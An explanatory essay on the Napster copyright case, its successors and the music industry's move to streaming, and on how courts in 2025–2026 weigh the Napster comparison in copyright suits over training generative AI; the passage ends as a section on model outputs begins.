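# Napster and music piracy as a precedent for the copyright fights over generative AI

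## Napster and the 2001 ruling against it

Napster was a free internet service, launched in June 1999, through which people copied songs from one another's computers. Record companies sued it that December. In February 2001 a US appeals court ruled that Napster was probably liable for its users' copyright infringement, and by July the copying on its network had stopped. Lawyers, scholars and journalists now use the case to argue about generative AI, which produces text, images or music. Its developers train their systems on very large numbers of existing works, and authors, publishers and record companies have sued many of them for copying those works without permission. How far Napster is a guide to how those suits will or should end depends on what the judges decided in its case, and much of that was provisional.

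### How the service worked

Shawn Fanning, a college student, and his co-founder Sean Parker built Napster around the MP3, a file format that compresses recordings so they take up little storage and transfer quickly over the internet. Anyone with a computer could already "rip" a compact disc into MP3 files, but it was hard to find a stranger who had the song one wanted.

A new user installed Napster's free software, chose a user name and put some MP3 files in a designated folder. At each login, the software checked the files' format and sent their names to Napster's servers, while the songs stayed on the user's computer. The servers merged everyone's file names into one searchable index, which changed constantly as users logged on and off. When a second user searched for an artist or a title, the servers looked for those words in the index and sent back a list of matches. The second user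 picked one, and Napster's server sent the internet address of the computer that held it. The two computers then connected for what is called peer-to-peer file sharing, in which the song went directly from one user to the other without passing through Napster's servers.

Napster stored an index but no music. Users had to log in to that index to find anything, and much of the later legal argument depended on this.

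In *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, the trial judge, Patel (2000), recorded that users were copying about 10,000 files a second, by Napster's own figures. The service was free and the company had no revenue. It planned to attract a very large audience first and make money from it later, through advertising, commissions or a paid version.

### Why the users were infringing

A copyright owner in the United States has exclusive rights that include reproducing and distributing the work. Doing either without permission or a legal excuse is direct infringement. Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's infringement, and its two main forms are contributory and vicarious. A&M Records and seventeen other record companies, all belonging to the five groups that then dominated the business, accused Napster of both. Songwriters and music publishers brought a parallel suit a month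 later. Since secondary liability requires a direct infringer, the plaintiffs first had to show that Napster's users had infringed.

In July 2000 Patel granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the disputed conduct before any trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the order two days later and gave its own ruling on 12 February 2001. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, Beezer (2001), writing for a panel of three judges, held that users who listed songs for others to copy violated the distribution right and users who downloaded them violated the reproduction right. Napster did not contest that basic finding on appeal. The evidence included a sample of 1,150 downloaded files drawn by a statistician working for the plaintiffs. He found that copyright holders owned or administered the rights to 1,002 of them, and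 he could identify only three whose owners clearly did not object to the sharing.

Napster argued that its users' copying was fair use, the US defence that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market. All four weighed against the users. On the first, Beezer found that turning a CD track into an MP3 was not transformative, because it did not give the song a new purpose or character. He also accepted that the copying was commercial even though no money changed hands, because people repeatedly got for free what they would otherwise have had to buy. Songs are creative works, which copyright protects more strongly than factual ones. Users also copied whole songs, which counted against them but did not rule out fair use, since the Supreme Court had excused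 the home taping of entire television programmes in 1984.

Napster also argued that particular uses were fair. One was sampling, where a user downloads a song to decide whether to buy the record. But Napster users kept a complete copy permanently, whereas the record companies' own samples were either clips of thirty to sixty seconds, for which retail sites paid royalties, or full songs that stopped playing after a short time. Another was space-shifting, in which people used Napster to reach, from a different computer, music they already owned on CD. Napster could point to the same appeals court, which had spoken approvingly of copying one's own files to a portable player. Beezer distinguished that case because a portable player exposes the music only to its owner, whereas a song listed on Napster becomes available to millions of strangers. Patel had doubted that many people used Napster this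 way, since they would have to leave the home computer running, travel to the office and log in again there. In one survey, about half the students questioned had previously owned less than a tenth of the songs they downloaded.

### The evidence of market harm

The experts disagreed mainly over the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. The judges found that Napster reduced CD sales among college students and made it harder for the record companies to start selling downloads.

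The first finding is the weaker of the two. It rested mainly on a survey of college students, 41 per cent of whom said or implied that Napster replaced CD purchases, while 21 per cent said that it helped them decide what to buy. A second study compared sales in shops near campuses with national sales in the first quarters of 1997 to 2000, and found that campus sales fell while national sales grew. Napster had existed for only the last of those four quarters. The fall was also steeper than average near colleges that had banned the service, which may mean that the bans followed heavy use, or that something else contributed to the fall. Patel acknowledged flaws in both reports but relied on them for limited purposes. Napster's expert reported that about 28 per cent of users had increased their music purchases, but she gave his report no weight because he had barely supervised his own survey.

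The second finding, on harm to the market for downloads, needed less measurement. The record companies had only just begun to sell downloads. Sony was offering 49 songs on its website, all of them free on Napster, and Universal and Warner were planning to launch later in 2000. Beezer reasoned that a free supply of the same files necessarily hurts an attempt to charge for them. He added that even if unauthorised copying lifts sales in one market, the copyright owner keeps the right to develop another. Under that rule, Napster could have won the argument about CD sales and still lost on the fourth factor.

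### Why Napster answered for its users

Contributory infringement is secondary liability for helping or encouraging another's infringement, and it requires that the helper knew, or had reason to know, of the infringement. Napster clearly helped, since it supplied the software, the search engine and the connection. Its knowledge was also well documented. Parker had written of the need to stay ignorant of users' real names and addresses "since they are exchanging pirated music", and the Recording Industry Association of America, the companies' trade body, had notified Napster of more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster said that it had cut off the users who offered those files, but the songs were still available from other users.

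Napster's best defence was the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Sony v. Universal City Studios*. Film studios had sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder, which viewers used to copy television programmes. The justices ruled that Sony was not liable, because the machine was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses" and a manufacturer is not liable merely for knowing that some buyers will misuse its product. Napster argued that it too had made a tool with lawful uses, such as promoting unsigned bands. Patel rejected this argument, partly because so little of the service's use was lawful. Eighteen professors of copyright law told the appeals court that she had misread *Sony*, and that anyone who wanted a law to suppress new technologies should ask Congress for one.

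Beezer partly agreed with the professors on this point. He wrote that the trial judge had focused too much on how people were using Napster and too little on how they could use it. He also refused to infer that Napster knew about infringement from the design of a peer-to-peer system. Napster lost because it knew of specific infringing files on its system, could have blocked the people supplying them, and failed to remove the material. Unlike Sony, which had no dealings with a Betamax after selling it, Napster ran its service every day.

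Vicarious infringement is secondary liability for profiting from infringement that one has the right and ability to stop, and Beezer held that the Betamax rule does not apply to it. Napster had no profits, but its future revenue depended on the size of its audience, and free popular music drew that audience. The company reserved the right on its website to close any account for any reason, and it could search its own index for artists and titles as easily as a user could. It therefore had to use that power fully, but its duty covered only the index because its servers could not read the contents of the files.

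For the same reason, the panel found the original injunction too broad. The plaintiffs would have to tell Napster which works and files were infringing, and Napster would then have to block them and police its index. Napster had asked instead to keep operating and pay a compulsory royalty at a rate set by the court. Beezer called this an "easy out". It would have taken away the copyright owners' power to refuse a licence or negotiate its terms.

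### The offer, the shutdown and the bankruptcy

The rock band Metallica had also sued Napster in April 2000, after a demo of its song "I Disappear" spread on the service and reached the radio. The band's lawyers delivered almost 60,000 pages identifying some 335,000 users who were allegedly sharing its music. The rapper Dr. Dre filed a similar suit a month later. Both cases settled in July 2001.

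In the month of the appeal ruling, Napster offered the record companies $1 billion over five years, to be paid out of a subscription service that did not yet exist. They turned it down. Without a settlement, Napster faced a worse outcome, because copyright owners can claim statutory damages, which are set by law for each infringed work and require no proof of actual loss. Today they range from $750 to $30,000 a work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Patel had valued Napster at between $60 million and $80 million. At today's top rate, damages for fewer than 550 songs would have exceeded even the higher figure.

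The revised injunction took effect in March 2001. Napster began by filtering file names, but users got round the filter by misspelling them. In July, Napster voluntarily switched off file transfers to install a new filter that recognised recordings by their sound. The trial judge then ordered the company to leave transfers off until it could get infringement of the notified works "down to zero". The appeals court temporarily lifted that order, but Napster did not restart the service. Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, later upheld the order in full, even though Napster was already blocking much of the notified music by then.

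In September 2001 Napster agreed to pay songwriters and publishers $26 million for past use of their music. It tried to rebuild itself as a paid service but could not get the licences it needed from the major labels. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2002 as part of a sale to the German media group Bertelsmann, which owned one of those labels. A judge blocked the sale that September, and in November the software company Roxio bought Napster's name and logos for $5.3 million.

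### What remained undecided

The case never went to trial. The 2001 ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the appeals judges considered only whether the plaintiffs would probably win and whether the trial judge had made a clear error. They expressly left for trial the major question of whether Napster could claim protection under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that limits the liability of some internet services for what their users do.

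Napster also pleaded copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to control something it does not cover, arguing that the record companies were colluding to control online distribution. Both courts rejected this defence at the injunction stage because the companies were only trying to control copies of their own works and had not granted Napster any licence whose terms could be abusive. Then in June 2001 Napster signed a licence with MusicNet, a joint venture of three of the five companies. According to Patel (2002), *In Re Napster, Inc. Copyright Litigation*, the contract restricted Napster's freedom to license music separately from any of the five until March 2002, including the two that had no part in MusicNet. She postponed a decision on liability and let Napster gather evidence on misuse and on whether the companies really owned the recordings. The companies had registered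 many of these as works made for hire, a status that would stop the artists from reclaiming their rights after 35 years. HITS Daily Double's *Patel Grants Napster* quoted her as saying that the companies' joint ventures "look bad, sound bad and smell bad". Napster went bankrupt before she could rule on any of these questions.

Every infringing copy in the Napster case sat on a user's computer, so no judge had to consider whether a company that copies works itself, for a new purpose of its own, might have a fair use defence. The ruling also did not settle how much a service must know or do before it is liable for its users' infringement. Judges were still arguing about that when the Supreme Court decided a case against the internet provider Cox in 2026.

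The reasoning relied heavily on Napster's index, the one list that all its users searched, which allowed the company to police them. Programs without such a list, including Gnutella, were already in circulation. A week after the decision, Hilden (2001), in *The Ninth Circuit's Napster Decision*, asked whether judges should issue a ruling that they could not broadly enforce against a technology bound to spread anyway. Napster's own lawyer, Pulgram, argued in *Napster's Side of the Story* that file sharing would grow however the lawsuits ended, and that the other systems would have no company for artists to deal with. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Patel had conceded part of the point in her first opinion, noting that her injunction was not a complete remedy because free music was available elsewhere online.

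## From lawsuits against file sharers to licensed streaming

When Napster switched off file transfers in July 2001, its users already had other programs that could find the same songs without a central index. Omitting the index also made legal sense, because Napster's index had counted heavily against it. The record companies needed four more years to win a ruling against companies behind such programs, and their revenue kept falling for about a decade after that.

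### Programs without an index

Grokster and Morpheus were two of the most popular successors. Grokster's software had some users' computers, called supernodes, keep temporary lists of the files on other users' machines. A search went to one supernode, which could pass it on to others. StreamCast's Morpheus ran on the Gnutella network, where in some versions no computer kept a list and each request passed from user to user. Neither company ran a server that handled searches or transfers, so neither knew which files people were copying at any moment.

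Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued Grokster and StreamCast. The plaintiffs' statistician found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on Grokster's network were copyrighted, and the defendants conceded that most downloads infringed. The defendants still won in the trial court in 2003 and in the Ninth Circuit in 2004. Unlike Napster, neither company knew of specific infringing files while it could still block them, so the claim of contributory infringement failed. Neither could supervise its users, so the claim of vicarious infringement failed too.

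On 27 June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result in *MGM v. Grokster*. In the opinion, which FindLaw reprints, Justice David Souter held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the device has lawful uses. Lawyers call this basis for liability inducement. Souter reasoned that the Betamax rule stopped judges from presuming an intent to promote infringement from the product alone, but did not require them to ignore direct evidence of that intent.

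There was plenty of such evidence. StreamCast had given away a Napster-compatible program to collect the addresses of Napster's users, and had drafted an advertisement asking where those users went "when the lights went off at Napster". Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was to get sued because that was the best way to get in the news. Grokster had set up its website to draw people who searched for "Napster". Souter also noted that neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files and that both sold advertising, so they earned more as copying grew. He treated these two facts as supporting evidence that would not have been enough alone.

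The justices left open how much lawful use protects a company that does not promote piracy. Three of them thought the evidence of lawful use in this case was too weak, and three others thought it was about as strong as Sony's had been. The question has mattered more since the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox in March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), contributory infringement now requires either inducement or a service tailored to infringement, and knowing that some customers infringe is not enough.

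Grokster closed in November 2005 and paid $50 million. StreamCast continued to fight its case and lost the following year. LimeWire, another Gnutella program, had almost 4 million users a day when thirteen record companies sued it in 2006. In May 2010 Judge Kimba Wood granted them summary judgment, ruling without a trial that LimeWire had induced copyright infringement. She cited LimeWire's efforts to attract infringing users, its financial dependence on them and its failure to adopt any serious filter.

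The companies then sought a separate award of damages for every user who had copied each song. Wood called this result "absurd", since the total could have reached trillions of dollars, and allowed only one award per recording. With about 10,000 recordings, damages could still range from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion. LimeWire settled for $105 million in May 2011, during the damages trial.

### The suits against individuals

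While the Grokster case was moving through the courts, the record companies also began suing people who shared files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed this campaign, documented it in detail. According to *RIAA v. The People* (EFF, 2008), investigators for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) used the same software as file sharers to search for the labels' recordings and noted the internet addresses of the computers offering them. Only an internet provider could match an address to a customer's name.

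At first the RIAA used a provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that let it demand customers' names from internet providers without filing a lawsuit. Verizon challenged this, and in December 2003 an appeals court ruled that the provision did not cover files stored on a customer's own computer. From January 2004 the record companies sued unnamed "John Does" instead and asked judges to order the providers to identify them.

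The recording industry filed the first 261 suits in September 2003. By late 2007 it had sued, threatened or settled with at least 30,000 people, according to EFF, and E-Commerce Times gave a figure of 35,000 when the RIAA abandoned the campaign at the end of 2008. Most people settled for between $3,000 and $11,000, which was usually cheaper than hiring a lawyer. The RIAA also targeted some people by mistake, accusing a Massachusetts grandmother of downloading rap with a program that did not run on her Macintosh and suing a West Virginia woman who had died months earlier.

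Very few defendants went to trial. The first was Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a single mother in Minnesota. In October 2007 a jury awarded the record companies $222,000 for 24 songs, or $9,250 a song. The judge threw out the verdict because he had wrongly told the jurors that leaving a song in a shared folder counted as distributing it, even if nobody downloaded it. He also urged Congress to reduce the penalties for people who infringed without making money. A second jury awarded $1.92 million, or $80,000 a song, and a third awarded $1.5 million. The judge cut both awards to $54,000, but in 2012 an appeals court reinstated the original $222,000. Joel Tenenbaum, a graduate student in Boston, admitted to sharing music, and in 2009 a jury set his damages at $675,000 for 30 songs, or $22,500 a song. The trial judge cut the award by nine-tenths, but an appeals court restored it.

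All of these awards were statutory damages. For each song, Thomas-Rasset finally owed more than 9,000 times the 99 cents that a legal download cost. LimeWire's settlement came to about $9,500 for each of the roughly 11,000 recordings in its case, so a company with millions of users owed almost the same amount per song as one user of a file-sharing program.

The effect of the suits on file sharing is hard to establish. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet and American Life Project, the share of internet users who admitted downloading music fell from 29 per cent in March 2003 to 14 per cent that winter, just after the first suits. But Pew's researchers acknowledged that news of the suits had also given people a new reason to lie. The monitoring firm BigChampagne, which counted users on the networks directly, found that traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. EFF took such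 numbers as proof that the campaign had failed. BigChampagne's later figures are less clear, since it counted about 10 million simultaneous users in May 2006 and an average of 9.35 million in 2007. The research firm NPD also found that the proportion of people sharing files held steady in 2007, while each of them downloaded more.

Sharing might have grown faster without the lawsuits, because home internet connections were improving throughout these years. Even EFF's lawyer Fred von Lohmann said in Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation* (2008) that the suits had surely deterred some people, though perhaps those people had only switched to copying from friends in private. The evidence fits the view that the suits modestly deterred file sharing but came nowhere near stopping it.

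### From failed subscriptions to iTunes

The legal alternatives were poor for much of this period. The major labels launched two subscription services in December 2001. Warner, EMI and Bertelsmann's BMG backed MusicNet, while Sony and Universal backed Pressplay. For about $10 a month, a MusicNet subscriber could stream 100 songs and download another 100, but the downloads stopped playing after 30 days and could not be transferred to a portable player. Neither service opened with music from all five major labels, so a listener who wanted everything had to pay for both and still got less than Napster had offered for free. Roxio, which had bought Napster's name, acquired Pressplay in 2003 and relaunched it as a legal Napster.

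Apple opened the iTunes Music Store in April 2003 with about 200,000 songs from all five groups at 99 cents each. The labels received roughly two-thirds of the price. Buyers kept their songs permanently and could burn them to CD or copy them to an iPod, Apple's portable player. The labels had insisted on copy protection, which limited the number of computers that could play a song. It also stopped purchases from playing on rival portable players, so customers with large collections had to stay with Apple, and the labels came to depend on a single shop. EMI dropped copy protection on iTunes in 2007. The others followed in 2009, when Apple in turn agreed to sell songs at 69 cents, 99 cents and $1.29.

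By 2008 Apple had sold 5 billion songs and was the largest music retailer in the United States. Yet the industry's international trade body estimated in January of that year that people still made 20 unauthorised downloads for every one they bought. Apple's store also weakened the labels' most profitable product, the album. Marketplace's *The music industry sings a sorrowful, flat note* (2015) pointed out that a customer who wanted one song could buy it for a dollar instead of paying perhaps $15 for the whole CD.

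### How streaming pays

Spotify, a Swedish company, launched in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011. Its listeners could instantly play almost any song, for free with advertisements or for about $10 a month without them. Sean Parker, Napster's co-founder, invested in the company.

Spotify puts an agreed share of its revenue, around two-thirds in total, into pools for the owners of recordings and songs, and divides each pool according to their share of all plays. If the pool for recordings in one country is $55 million in a month, a label with 30 per cent of the plays receives $16.5 million and pays its artists according to their contracts. The rate per play is not fixed, so if listeners play twice as much music for the same fees, each play earns half as much. A subscriber's fee goes mostly to the owners of music that other people play, even if that subscriber listens only to one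 obscure band.

EFF had proposed a similar plan in 2008, under which fans would pay about $5 a month to share whatever they liked on any software, and collecting societies would divide the money by popularity. Spotify's licences leave much more power with the labels, which negotiate their own terms and can withhold their catalogues. The labels used that power to get shares and advances as well as royalties. Around the time of the launch, the major labels and Merlin, an agency for independent labels, acquired about 18 per cent of Spotify's shares. A 2011 contract, which *The Verge* published four years later, guaranteed Sony advances of up to $42.5 million over three years. In 2018, after Spotify went public, Warner sold its shares for about $504 million and shared part of the proceeds with its artists.

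### How far revenue fell and recovered

US recorded-music revenue, measured by what customers paid, peaked at $14.6 billion in 1999. It was lowest on that measure in 2014, at $6.97 billion as first reported by the RIAA. In 2024 it reached $17.7 billion, 84 per cent of it from streaming (Bass, 2025, *2024 Year-End Revenue Report*). But consumer prices had risen by about 88 per cent since 1999, so the table converts all three years to 2024 dollars, using annual averages of the index in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913*.

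| Year | Retail value at the time | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $14.6 billion | $27.5 billion |
| 2014 | $6.97 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion |

After inflation, the business lost about two-thirds of its revenue in fifteen years, and in 2024 revenue was still 36 per cent below the peak. RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Revenue Report* (2026) gives $11.5 billion for 2025, but this is the wholesale value, the money that reaches labels and artists, so it cannot be compared with the 1999 figure. Wholesale revenue grew by 3.1 per cent in 2025, while consumer prices rose by 2.7 per cent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025*, so there was almost no real growth.

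### How much of the fall was due to piracy

Economists have disagreed for two decades about whether file sharing reduced record sales. Comparing an album's downloads with its sales is misleading because popular albums are both downloaded and bought more often. In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007) wanted something that changed the amount of downloading without changing Americans' taste in music, so they used German school holidays. German teenagers supplied many of the files that Americans downloaded, and had more time to share them when school was out. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf matched 1.75 million downloads from late 2002 with the weekly US sales of 680 albums, and found an effect on sales that they could not distinguish from zero.

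Stan Liebowitz, the most persistent critic of that result, objected that it came from comparing albums with one another, which could miss the effect if file sharing reduced sales of all albums together. In *Testing File-Sharing's Impact on Music Album Sales in Cities* (2008), he used differences between US cities in the spread of internet access, and concluded that file sharing had caused the entire fall in album sales and that sales would otherwise have grown. But internet access is an indirect measure of file sharing, and it also gave people other entertainment, which could itself have reduced album sales.

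Most other studies have found some harm, so an effect of zero is unlikely, but the size of the effect is disputed. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf wrote in 2010 that piracy could perhaps explain up to a fifth of the decline, while Liebowitz read the same literature as pointing to most or all of it. The timing is consistent with more than one cause. Revenue had already dropped to about $11.9 billion in 2003, and iTunes sales of single songs cannot explain much of that drop. But nearly two-thirds of the fall in dollars came later, when Americans could buy single songs legally as well as copy them for free.

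Lost revenue also matters to copyright policy because it might reduce the supply of good music. Joel Waldfogel tested this in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012). He combined critics' retrospective lists of the best albums with data on how much people bought and played each year's music as it aged. None of these measures showed a decline in quality after Napster. He attributed this to digital technology, which had also made music much cheaper to record, promote and distribute, so that independent labels could release work the majors would have passed over. Without piracy, those lower costs might have led to even more good music, so his result does not show that piracy was harmless to creation. It also provides little information about the musicians and labels who lost income.

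### What ended the crisis

The record companies won against Napster in 2001, Grokster in 2005 and LimeWire in 2010. Revenue fell after the first two victories and stayed near its low after the third. Better products did not bring a quick recovery either. Music Business Worldwide's *Dear Apple* reported in 2015 that the market had shrunk by almost $10 billion, adjusted for inflation, since iTunes opened, and had kept shrinking after Spotify arrived. The market clearly turned around in 2016, when US retail revenue rose by 11.4 per cent and more than half of it came from streaming for the first time (Fortune, 2017).

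That timing suggests that paid subscriptions were the immediate cause. Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel studied Spotify's effects in the years just before and found that it displaced both piracy and paid downloads. They estimated that its royalties roughly made up for the lost sales, so streaming at first had little effect on the industry's total revenue. Streaming began to increase revenue once tens of millions of people were paying every month, including many who had been buying little music.

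The court victories contributed less directly, by keeping large investors and established companies away from unlicensed services and by preserving the labels' right to refuse a licence. Without that right, the labels could hardly have obtained shares and advances from Spotify. There is also some evidence that enforcement can move listeners towards legal services. When Sweden made it easier to identify file sharers in 2009, internet traffic fell and music sales rose, though much of the effect faded within months as few prosecutions followed.

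Spotify would have needed licences even if Napster had won, because it sends the music from its own servers. But it would have had to compete for subscribers with a free service that was legal, well financed and easy to use. The free services it actually faced were illegal, often carried spyware and kept closing, which made it easier to charge $10 a month.

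## What the courts have made of the comparison

Since 2023 copyright owners have sued most of the leading developers of generative AI. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Authors and newspapers sued OpenAI, authors sued Meta, and authors and a group of music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic. In June 2024 the major labels sued Suno and Udio, whose programs generate whole songs from a text prompt.

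A developer may copy a work when acquiring it, when training a model on it, and when the model reproduces part of it for a user. The Napster judges dealt only with people swapping finished songs, so their reasoning applies much better to some of these stages than to others.

### Acquiring the works

The comparison is closest where a developer took books from a pirate library, a website that offers unauthorised copies for free. OpenAI downloaded books from one called Library Genesis, or LibGen, and used them to train two of its earlier language models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In September 2026 the authors suing OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York for partial summary judgment. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that OpenAI behaved "like teenagers in the 2000s", taking for free what it knew it could buy. It says the main difference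 was that OpenAI's reasons were far more commercial.

The Class Plaintiffs cited the Napster ruling for this, but their argument puts OpenAI in the position of Napster's users. They also relied on a 2005 appeals court decision against a woman who had downloaded more than a thousand songs. The judges held that a downloaded song kept on a hard drive for later use directly replaces a purchase. That case is the better match because the defendant made the copies herself.

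OpenAI had filed its own motion a day earlier. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) does not mention Napster. It argues that downloading and training were one use with one new purpose, and relies mainly on *Google Books*, a 2015 decision that let Google scan millions of books for a search engine. The judges in that case did not ask whether scanning was fair by itself. But Google's books came from libraries that already owned them, so the decision excused nobody from paying for a copy. The memorandum also cites a case that Connectix, a software company, won on fair use although Sony accused it of downloading an illicit copy of PlayStation code. That case is closer to OpenAI's, but Connectix had also bought a PlayStation.

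Two federal judges in California had already split on the point in June 2025. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He added that copying a book from a pirate site infringes even if the developer immediately trains on it and then deletes it. OpenAI dismisses that remark as unnecessary to the decision, since Anthropic had kept its pirated books.

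Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the deal in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement covers about 482,000 titles at roughly $3,100 each, a third of what Jammie Thomas-Rasset owed per song. Statutory damages on that many titles could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to settle even if it thought it might win an appeal. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning, and Stein is free to reject it.

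Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had also downloaded books from LibGen, but he found that it did so only to train its models, and he treated the downloads as part of that use. In his view, the piracy could still count against a developer whose downloads helped keep pirate libraries going, but the authors suing Meta had no evidence of that. The authors suing OpenAI have tried to supply such evidence through an expert, who quotes operators of pirate libraries saying the sites "were dying" until AI companies got in touch, though the operators have an obvious interest in seeming important.

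Stein may therefore have to decide why OpenAI wanted the books. OpenAI says it downloaded them solely for training. The Class Plaintiffs reply that it also used them for several other purposes, but the public version of their brief blacks out most of the details.

One claim against Meta survived Chhabria's ruling, and it resembles the Napster case more than any other. Meta downloaded many of its books through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system in which a user's computer normally sends pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. If Meta's computers did this, Meta distributed books to strangers much as Napster's users distributed songs.

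### Training

Napster copied no songs, so the record companies had to prove that it was responsible for what its users did. An AI developer makes copies itself every time it trains a model, so the plaintiffs can skip that step. But they face a stronger fair use defence. Napster's users wanted the songs to listen to them. In training, a language model predicts the next word of an excerpt, compares its prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, millions of times. OpenAI argues that the aim is to learn general patterns of language, which nobody owns.

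In 2024 the record industry likened Anthropic to Napster. EFF prefers a comparison to Sony's Betamax case. Neither case is a good guide to training, because users did the disputed copying in both, whereas AI developers copy works themselves. Betamax shows that copying a complete work can be fair, and Napster shows that new technology does not excuse a copy that replaces a sale. On copying by developers, lawyers on both sides argue more about *Google Books* and *Google v. Oracle*, the 2021 decision that let Google reuse Oracle's programming code in Android phones.

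In November 2025 the record industry's trade bodies told an appeals court that cassettes and file sharing were "dwarfed in scope and jeopardy" by AI services, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026). They complained that AI songs flood streaming platforms and take a share of the royalties. This injury differs from the one Napster caused, because most of those songs are not copies of anything.

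Lawyers call this theory market dilution. It holds that AI output harms copyright owners by flooding the market with competing works, even when those works copy nothing from theirs. A model trained on romance novels, for example, might let people publish thousands of new ones that resemble no existing book but still draw readers away from the novels used in training. Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative, but they disagreed about dilution. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. Chhabria thought that was a poor analogy because no pupil can produce countless books in almost no time. In his view, dilution would make most unlicensed training unlawful, and Meta won largely because the authors suing it had barely raised the theory and offered no useful evidence for it.

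On 1 September 2026 the US government intervened on OpenAI's side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argued that training is fair use and that Chhabria misunderstood market harm. Copyright covers an author's expression, not a genre, so the statement argued that only works substantially similar to the original can cause the kind of harm that counts. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. On Chhabria's logic, it argued, she would have owed Hemingway something for every piece she published. It also argued that licence fees would leave the field to the largest technology companies and help foreign competitors.

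The government has precedent on its side, and Chhabria himself acknowledged that this sort of indirect competition had never decided a case. The wording of the law is more favorable to the authors. Under it, judges must consider the effect of the use on the market for the work, and it does not say that the effect must come from a similar work. Evidence of flooding is also growing. The streaming service Deezer reported in July 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads, although upload figures don't measure what people listen to.

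The government's filing also poses a problem for OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Justice insisted that judges examine each use of a work separately, so as to keep training separate from outputs, and it took no position on how developers acquire their books. The authors rely on the same principle when they ask Stein to judge the LibGen downloads separately from the training that followed.

The Class Plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI designed its models to produce works that compete with those of authors, citing its internal documents and statements by its head of writing quality. Chhabria wrote that such a design would make the first fair use factor, which concerns purpose, favour authors. OpenAI answers that more than a billion people use its models for an enormous range of tasks unrelated to books.

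### The first appeal ruling on AI training

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first US appeals court to rule on copying to train an AI system. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), it ruled against Ross, a start-up that had built a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an established legal research service whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, above each judicial opinion. Ross trained its system to recognise good answers using about 25,000 memos, for which its contractors had turned thousands of headnotes into questions and paired them with passages from opinions.

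Ross's search engine showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. The judges focused instead on the purpose of the training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions, but used the headnotes because they were easier. It had taken less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's headnotes, but the judges regarded each one as a complete work. Ross had also advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

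The ruling has clear limits. Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system generated no new text. Thomson Reuters had also urged the judges not to treat it as a generative AI case, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The ruling also does not bind judges in New York, California or Massachusetts, where the main generative AI suits are.

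Interest groups have drawn opposite lessons from *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion, was written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the decision as a disservice to fair use. The court's reasoning probably threatens Suno more than OpenAI, because Suno learned from songs in order to make songs, while a general chatbot does many things that no novel does.

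### Outputs

If a chatbot gives a user a copyrighted text, the public gets the work through the developer's service, as it did with Napster. But the text comes from the developer's own computers, so the copyright owner can accuse the developer of direct infringement as well as of responsibility for what the user asked for.

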